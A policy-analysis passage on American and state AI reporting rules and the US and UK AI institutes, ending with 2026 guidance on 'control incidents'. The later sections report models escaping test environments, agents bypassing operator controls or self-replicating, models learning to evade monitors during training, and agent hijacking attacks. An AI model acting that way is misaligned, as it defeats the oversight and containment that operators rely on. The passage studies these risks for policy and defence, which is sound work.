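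Developers had to describe any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from intruders. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights and what protected the weights. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, the results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

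Nobody can tell from a training plan whether the finished model will be dangerous, so Biden based the reporting requirement on computing power instead. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because even a small specialised model could help someone make a pathogen. The requirement also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform a theoretical 10^20 operations a second.

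On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. That September the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and it noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use." The reporting duty therefore applied mostly to the next generation of models, and the government needed more than one survey to learn about them in time.

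### The unfinished rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in the Federal Register, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would email the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a qualifying cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from its answer and seven to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the bureau.

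The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. A company with fast enough links could therefore not avoid reporting by splitting its chips between two sites. The bureau would cover biological models in a separate survey.

The bureau estimates that the reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may be low, as agencies' estimates of paperwork often are, but even several times as many hours would be trivial for a company that can afford such a training run.

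The more serious criticism concerned the threshold. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using the amount of computing to decide who must report. Compute measures the effort put into a model, which is only loosely related to the model's danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to catch. It also catches large models that are harmless. The bureau promised to update the figures, but this would help only while its leaders cared about keeping them current.

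By contrast, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asked for a voluntary channel through which company employees and third parties could also report. Under the bureau's draft, the government would learn only what the company itself reported. An engineer who knew that her employer had left out a bad test result would have had no obvious place to send it.

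The bureau never issued a final rule. Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in a twice-yearly agenda, and the fall 2024 edition put the reporting rule at the "final rule stage," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The bureau still listed it at that stage in the spring 2025 edition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published in September 2025, more than seven months after Trump revoked the order behind the rule.

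The agenda entry is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, since agencies often carry old items from one edition to the next. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later Commerce agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention the rule, even among the withdrawn ones. But the firm selects rules that matter to importers and exporters, so the omission does not prove that the bureau withdrew this one.

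The bureau drew its authority from the Defense Production Act through Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012 to delegate powers under the Act. Trump left that order in place when he revoked Biden's Order 14110. To go ahead with the rule, the bureau would have had to remove a citation of Order 14110 from the text and give a new justification. With no sponsor, the proposal had effectively stalled by the autumn of 2025.

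### Identifying the foreign customers of cloud companies

Developers can rent the computing clusters they need to train large models, so Biden's order also covered cloud companies. These provisions built on an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Trump was worried about hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets.

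Biden added AI to these requirements. Under section 4.2, providers would also have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model on their machines, if the model could be used for malicious hacking, and would have to get the same information from foreign companies that resold their services. The identity checks on resellers' customers were to cover names, addresses, means of payment and login IP addresses. On 29 January 2024, Commerce combined the two presidents' instructions in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. In a statement, the bureau compared the checks to the "Know Your Customer" rules that other industries already follow.

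ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the scheme could weaken cybersecurity by diverting staff from finding actual attacks. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that includes the Center for Data Innovation, cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to enter American networks and stayed there undetected for a long time. An identity check at sign-up would probably not have stopped the group.

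The example is good evidence that the rule would be a weak defence against skilled hackers, but it is less relevant to the AI clause. A spy can work unnoticed through somebody else's account, but a training run that uses perhaps 100,000 chips for weeks and costs the customer tens of millions of dollars is much harder to hide. A front company could still rent the machines under a false identity, and the checks would have had to be good enough to expose it.

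This proposal had reached the final-rule stage in the fall 2024 agenda too. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed, not enacted, in a March 2025 copy. It is missing from the highlights of the spring 2025 agenda. Trump's revocation removed the basis for the AI clause but left his own 2021 order in force, so the bureau could have finished the identity checks under that order. If a security purpose were enough to save a measure, this one should have been easy to save, because its purpose was purely security-based and it originated with a Republican president.

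### Whether the Defense Production Act gave the power

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that presidents could secure supplies for national defence. Opponents of Order 14110 argued that Biden was using the Act for a different purpose. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued before a House subcommittee in March 2024 that a statute for increasing production does not let a president supervise the development of a civilian technology because he thinks it may be dangerous. Twenty state attorneys general also argued in a letter that the Act gave Biden no such power.

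Commerce's reply, in the Federal Register notice of September 2024, begins with section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand reports from any person, by regulation or subpoena, as he finds necessary to administer the Act. Congress added that this includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

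The department then had to explain how chatbots related to defence. It pointed out that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance sensors and security software already use AI. It argued that the government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build the strongest models, and whether it should encourage more of them. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable enough for equipment in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, the department said that defence manufacturers must be ready for hostile states and terrorists to use such models, so it wanted test results on biological weapons and self-replication.

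This reading is convincing for clusters and for the protection of weights. Counting large clusters is an ordinary industrial survey, and Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, fairly cited its "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The reading is less convincing for red-team results. The public has an obvious interest in knowing whether a model can help a terrorist, but the Commerce Department had to present this as a question about the readiness of arms manufacturers. The quarterly reports also have no end date, which makes them look more like supervision than a study.

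No court ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked the order. Commerce's position might have been harder to defend after June 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. But section 705 includes the words "in his discretion", and a court would have had to give them some effect. The government would probably have won on most of the reporting duty, but the part covering safety tests, which people worried about catastrophe wanted most, might have been struck down.

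Relying on the Act also limited who could see the reports. Section 705 forbids officials from publishing what they collect unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so legislators and the public would have had no regular access.

The reporting rule casts doubt on the view that a proposal survives if its supporters describe it in terms of security and competition. In its legal argument for the rule, four months before Trump took office, Commerce justified the reports by the needs of the armed forces and the international competitiveness of American industry. It also suggested that the reports might lead the government to stimulate the development of models. Trump's Order 14179 had much the same aims, but no one in his administration defended the rule.

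Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but describes the oversight of frontier models as voluntary. Under a voluntary system, the government can ask a company for information without settling what section 705 allows, and the company can decline.

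### What the states kept and what they dropped

California's legislature had tried a stricter approach while Biden's order was still in force. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify any customer, foreign or American, who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

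Wiener dropped several provisions in August 2024, including a new state body to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks they see in using their models internally. All covered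 developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the office about any critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

Newsom had criticised the vetoed bill's focus on large models, yet SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test that places its heaviest duties on the largest companies. The duties changed more, as SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement, conditions on starting a training run and identity checks by cluster operators. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that clause. The size threshold therefore probably mattered less to the veto than Newsom's message suggested.

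But SB 53 did answer the concern IAPS had raised about the federal rule, because it protects employees who report catastrophic risks from retaliation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, with which large developers must register. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

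In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, one of the provisions Wiener had given up. Audits let someone other than the developer check whether its reports are true. Officials in California and New York will mostly have to rely on what companies tell them, unless an employee comes forward.

These laws only partly replace section 4.2. People who think little was lost in 2025 can argue that no federal rule set a deadline for reporting accidents or made companies publish safety plans, so in those respects developers now have more legal duties than they had under Biden. Those who think governments gave up something essential can reply that California and New York do not require the information that only section 4.2 would have provided, about clusters and future training runs.

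### Attempts to override the states

Developers who disliked the state laws could hope for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz supported a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

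Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests, because Cruz and others who favoured it joined the majority once a compromise had collapsed and they knew they would lose. Still, many Republicans did not want their own states to lose laws on child safety, deepfakes or musicians' voices, and the moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange. Its supporters tried again that autumn, this time by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed.

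Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Department of Commerce to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so SB 53 came into force three weeks later as planned, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order.

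In one clause, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A federal reporting duty could therefore return as a way to remove stricter state ones. The idea is also open to the objection Chilson made against Biden, because Congress wrote the commission's statute for telephone companies and broadcasters and did not mention AI developers. Congress could settle the matter by legislating, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, covers both reporting and preemption.

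### One cluster under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company with a billion dollars in annual revenue owns a cluster of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform 10^20 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the company might get 40% of that theoretical maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

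The 2024 rule covers clusters with a maximum "greater than" 10^20 operations per second and training runs of "more than" 10^26 operations. A cluster of exactly 10^20 would therefore fall outside it, and a run would count only if it continued past the 29th day. This example therefore assumes that the company has a few more chips than such a cluster and trains for 35 days, starting on 1 June.

If the rule had been in force and the company had made its plans by the new year, it would have had to email the Bureau of Industry and Security by 15 January, four and a half months before the run began, because that notice covers everything planned up to 15 July. If the company had made its plans in March, the notice would have been due on 15 April, about six and a half weeks before the run began. After each notice, the company would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security,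 ownership of the weights and any red-team tests.

The test results would arrive much later, because the model had to be trained before it could be tested. The run would end in early July, and the company would report again on the 15th. If the bureau sent its questions the same day, the answers would be due in mid-August. The rule did not require the company to delay release, so the model could have come out in July, before any official saw the results.

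The timetable would also let a company finish a training run before reporting it. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June would not have to report it until 15 July, ten days after the run had ended. This is unlikely for a company that has to buy 100,000 chips first, but quite possible for one that already has them. As chips get faster and a run of 10^26 operations takes days, more runs would fit between two reporting dates.

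In reality, the same company had no duty in summer 2025 to report the cluster or the run to any American government. The federal duty had ended, the proposed rule was not binding, and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. If the company had a voluntary agreement with CAISI, it could give CAISI access to the model.

Now suppose the company starts the same run in January 2027. It must already have published its safety framework under California law and must register in New York. Neither state requires it to announce the cluster or the run. Once employees are using the model, the company must cover the risks of that use in its next summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must publish a report when it releases the model. After a serious safety incident, it must notify New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger.

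| | 2024 rule, had it taken effect | Summer 2025 | State laws by January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Commerce, usually in advance | No report | No report in California or New York |
| Planned training run | Commerce, usually in advance | No report | No report in California or New York |
| Test results | Commerce, within 30 days of its questions | CAISI, if the company agrees | Public summary at release |
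| Risks from internal use | Only if Commerce asks | No report | California, usually every three months |
| Serious incident | No separate deadline | No report | New York in 72 hours; California in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Who can read it | Officials, in confidence | CAISI and the company | State officials; the public sees frameworks and release reports |

If a training run had used rented machines in 2024, their owner would have reported the cluster and an American customer would have reported the run. The Commerce Department would have learned of a foreign customer's run from the cloud provider, if the department had finished its customer-identification rule. California and New York have no equivalent for either kind of customer.

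### Notice before training and notice after an incident

With several months' notice of a large training run, officials could have found testers with the right security clearances and checked whether the company's defences were good enough before there were any weights to steal. They could also have noticed that an unknown company was assembling a very large cluster. An incident report comes too late for any of this, and stolen weights cannot be recovered once they have been copied.

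But a notice about a model that does not exist yet contains little about how dangerous it will be. Officials would have had to combine it with later tests, and the rule gave them no power to delay a release if they disliked what they found. The reports would also have put every leading developer's plans into one government file, an attractive target for spies. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

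Incident reports are better evidence of danger because they describe things that have happened, and they can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. They also depend less on compute as a measure of risk, although California requires them only from developers above the compute threshold. Their weakness is the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as critical only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company that discovers a break-in before anyone is hurt may therefore not have to report it, although that is when a warning would be most useful to other developers.

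California's quarterly summaries come closest to filling the gap, because they cover models the public has not seen. But they describe the developer's own view of its risks, and they begin only once there is a model to use. The EU's AI Act has a closer equivalent of section 4.2, which requires developers to notify the European Commission about the largest models.

It is hard to say how much the American government lost in practice. Commerce had the answers to its January 2024 survey for a year before Trump revoked the order, but had to keep them secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials learned anything useful or acted on it. Supporters of advance notice have to argue from what a competent agency could have done with the reports.

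California could add such a notice without redesigning its law. SB 53 already counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The company in the example would become a frontier developer on the first day of its run, about a month before it crossed the threshold, and legislators would only need to require it to notify the Office of Emergency Services.

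## The renamed institutes in the United States and Britain

Companies have no federal duty to report training runs, so the American government learns about unreleased frontier models mainly from those that choose to show them to CAISSI, the office that began as US AISI. The office still looks for much the same dangers as in 2024, and more companies now give it access. But it has lost three directors since February 2025, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name, but it has far more money than CAISSI and more influence over the rest of its government.

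### The American mandate before and after June 2025

Congress never wrote a mandate for US AISI, so its tasks are set out in announcements and presidential documents. When the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, it wanted standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, from April 2024, also lists work under Biden's order, such as guidance on red-teaming and watermarks. The institute also ran a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including universities, unions and nonprofits. In April 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to design and run tests of advanced models that raised national security concerns, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024).

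In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for developers who wanted their models tested. He told it to check whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether the model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models.

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for CAISI, which overlap with this mandate but differ from it in several places.

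| Task | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators |
| Dangers to test for | Cyber, biological and chemical; autonomous action | "Demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical as examples |
| Guidance | Safety, red-teaming, marking of synthetic content | Security and voluntary standards |
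| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign rules; secure American dominance of standards |
| Outside partners | Companies, universities, unions, nonprofits | Companies, evaluators and federal agencies |

CAISI kept US AISI's testing work almost intact, and even its description as industry's "primary point of contact" comes from Biden's memorandum. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society treated that phrase as a break with US AISI, which had also meant to work with universities and civil society (Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*). She is right that Lutnick's list omits those groups, but her own account shows that the narrowing began earlier. At NIST's first workshop for the institute, in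 November 2023, officials proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked them to consider bias and discrimination in every group. They did not take up the idea and turned the proposed group into one on "Safety & Security".

The foreign tasks are the largest addition. Lutnick wanted the office to compare American models with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign AI, and look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later. These tasks need many of the same skills as testing an American model for dangerous capabilities. The office's other foreign task, opposing foreign regulation, is diplomatic work and needs few of those skills.

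The clearest losses are autonomous action, which Biden had named and Lutnick left out of his examples, and the work on marking synthetic content.

The office might not have survived. On Trump's first day, his personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing staff who were still on probation, which included almost everyone at the young institute. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued for keeping the institute that March in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He agreed with Republicans that "AI safety" had come to cover too much, but pointed out that the institute's own staff mostly worried about catastrophes, while its parent agency, NIST, was preoccupied with bias and misinformation. He argued that the government would need to measure whether frontier models could help malicious people cause a catastrophe, so if it closed the institute, it would have to build another.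 Ball joined the White House the following month and helped draft the AI Action Plan, which made CAISI the lead office for evaluating national security risks.

By March 2026 the office described its purpose in more commercial terms. In a presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Tests for dangerous capabilities can fit under secure deployment, but the slide does not show that they were the office's best-known work.

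### Britain's change of February 2025

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the British government said its institute was to test advanced systems, do safety research and share what it learned. The tests were to cover abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, harm to society (including biased output), weaknesses in a system's own safeguards, and loss of human control.

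When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he promised that its work would not change. He said it would study risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Bias, part of the second subject in 2023, was no longer a focus.

Both governments therefore made a similar cut to their institutes' remits, but Britain added crimes against its own residents, while the United States added competition with foreign developers. Kyle did not give the British institute the job of opposing other countries' regulation.

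Kyle's examples also left out loss of control, but the institute kept working on it. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself across computers. The tests divide this into smaller tasks, such as renting computing power and obtaining a model's weights. The strongest model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, though it did worse on the hardest versions. In July the institute launched a £15 million fund, with foreign and private partners, for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. "Security" in Britain therefore still included loss of control, the danger that had most worried delegates at Bletchley Park, so Kyle's promise of continuity was accurate for frontier risks, though not for bias.

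### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second American renaming had less to do with the office itself than with an order to the whole executive branch. On 29 September 2026, after lunch with the heads of several technology companies, Trump ordered the branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he thought the old term undersold the technology. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) identifies the directive as Order 14434 and attributes the new vocabulary in NIST's publications to it.

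Within about two weeks, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it used on guidance published on 16 October. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. Trump's order defined the new term as whatever federal statutes already call artificial intelligence (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*), and did not claim that anyone had built a superintelligent system. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to settle on a federal definition (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*).

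In late November the office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This renaming therefore changed the mandate even less than the first one did.

### What the office tested and what it published

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The office already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that all five major American frontier developers were now taking part, a count that excludes Meta.

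Developers often give the office versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve gas if it refuses to discuss the subject. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements also allow tests after release and work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, which US AISI set up in November 2024 and which has kept its name through both renamings.

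By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released. This is strong evidence that testing continued, but the total isn't broken down by year, so it can't show whether the work sped up or slowed down after June 2025. It also doesn't measure how thorough the tests were. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the office lacked the staff and computing power for rigorous testing, compared with the companies it was examining.

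At least some of the tests found real problems in American products, which shows that a voluntary tester without legal powers can do useful work when the developer wants flaws fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within a business day.

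The published evaluations lean towards foreign models. US AISI and its British counterpart published joint tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024. Under its new name, the American office published detailed evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. NIST also lists another joint exercise with the British institute, an agreement to help the government's procurement agency evaluate AI before buying it, and a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on testing systems without exposing confidential data.

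In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the web page section about its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August members of Congress began asking about the halt.

The halt was not complete. CAISSI's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The assessment carries the office's old name, so CAISI must have finished it between mid-June and the autumn renaming. Perhaps the halt began in late June, or officials made an exception for Chinese models. An exception would fit the 2025 mandate well, but Americans would then know more about the flaws of foreign systems than about those of the models most of them use.

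### Budgets, staff and influence

In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the American office's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In July, Transformer had counted about $15 million for the year and described British funding as almost six times as large. The two comparisons imply similar British budgets, about $80 million from AP's figures and just under $90 million from Transformer's.

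The difference arises mostly because Transformer counted a loan as well as the $10 million that Congress had appropriated. It included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology. Transformer's ratio better reflects what the two offices could spend in 2026, while AP's better reflects the money they can count on after the loan runs out.

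UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff, by Transformer's count, which left it with almost twice as much money per employee. The difference matters because testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power as well as people. NIST was short of money before Trump's second term. By April 2024 it had asked Congress for $65 million to carry out its main duties under Biden's order.

Transformer compared the documents that companies publish with their new models. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but a company may leave out CAISI's findings, especially if the work was classified. The two offices share research under a memorandum of understanding, so the United States may also learn some of what UK AISI finds.

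Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested Mythos only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

UK AISI cannot give companies orders either, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director.

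### Directors and the White House

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, left in February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* credits her with the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. A director appointed under one president often leaves under the next, so her departure is weak evidence of interference.

The removal of Collin Burns is much stronger evidence. Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. The White House forced him out four days later because officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over the military use of its models. A government has good reason to worry when a tester owns part of a company he tests, but Burns had given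 up his shares. Few people have worked on frontier models without working for one of the companies that make them, so a ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates.

Chris Fall, an experienced science official, replaced him but resigned in July. A Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Steps Down*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also ran the office, which still had no permanent head in November.

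That month AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. AP's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The account is credible but unconfirmed, and it leaves unclear whether White House staff can change a finding or only see it early.

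Critics told AP that the arrangement could let the president's staff soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to Trump might bring the office more attention and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports the second group, since Leung's post in Downing Street does not seem to have hurt her institute's testing. But UK AISI can publish evidence that contradicts a minister, which CAISSI cannot do if the halt on its assessments continues.

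Trump has also created a body that may take over some of the office's role. The Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October 2026, has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should deal with advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, and Trump may extend its work or move it elsewhere. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that putting Clayton in charge treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and presidential discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

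### How loss of control came back as a security incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten recommended practices for companies that train and test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the operator's controls, such as limits on the agent's task or measures that keep humans in charge.

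The first step towards the guidance was a paragraph in the Action Plan of July 2025. The White House wanted government and industry to add AI to their existing incident response plans, so that a failing system would do less damage to critical services. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quotes that paragraph at the start of a NIST workshop in May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. That summer several companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments, and by October the agencies were giving advice on agents that bypass their operators' controls.

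The guidance distinguishes a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident by the role of the AI system. According to an article in the National Law Review, the system is the source of a control incident and the target of an ordinary one. Suppose a company is testing a software-repair agent in a sealed environment. If the agent finds a badly configured gateway and uses it to break into another firm's server without being told to, the company has a control incident and the other firm has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the agent starts looking for a way out and a monitor stops it in time, the company may have a "near-miss", which the guidance also covers.

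But if an outsider planted a hidden command in the software and the agent obeyed it, the agencies would not treat this as a control incident, because they count an attacker's commands as instructions. This distinguishes a model that somebody fooled from one that departed from its task on its own, although investigators may have trouble telling the two apart.

Much of the advice would be familiar to anyone who defends computer networks. Operators should give each agent access only to what its task requires, limit its connections to an approved list, and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these defences. Some of the other advice applies only to AI. Investigators should keep the model's weights and records of its reasoning, and should check important facts with humans and with models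 from a different family. Monitors need protection from the agents they watch, because an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor.

The most unusual recommendation is for "training-safe recovery". If a developer responds to an incident during training by punishing only the behaviour that monitors caught, the model may learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour. The agencies therefore ask developers to correct the model in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Researchers who study loss of control have worried about this problem for years, and it now appears in a document that carries the NSA's name.

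The language of security made this return easier. An official can decide whether an agent crossed an operator's boundary without taking a position on whether machines have goals or might one day threaten humanity. Existing security teams also know how to handle incidents, severity scores and logs. The drawback is that the definition of a control incident depends on what the operator wanted, so an agent that follows a harmful order has not caused one.

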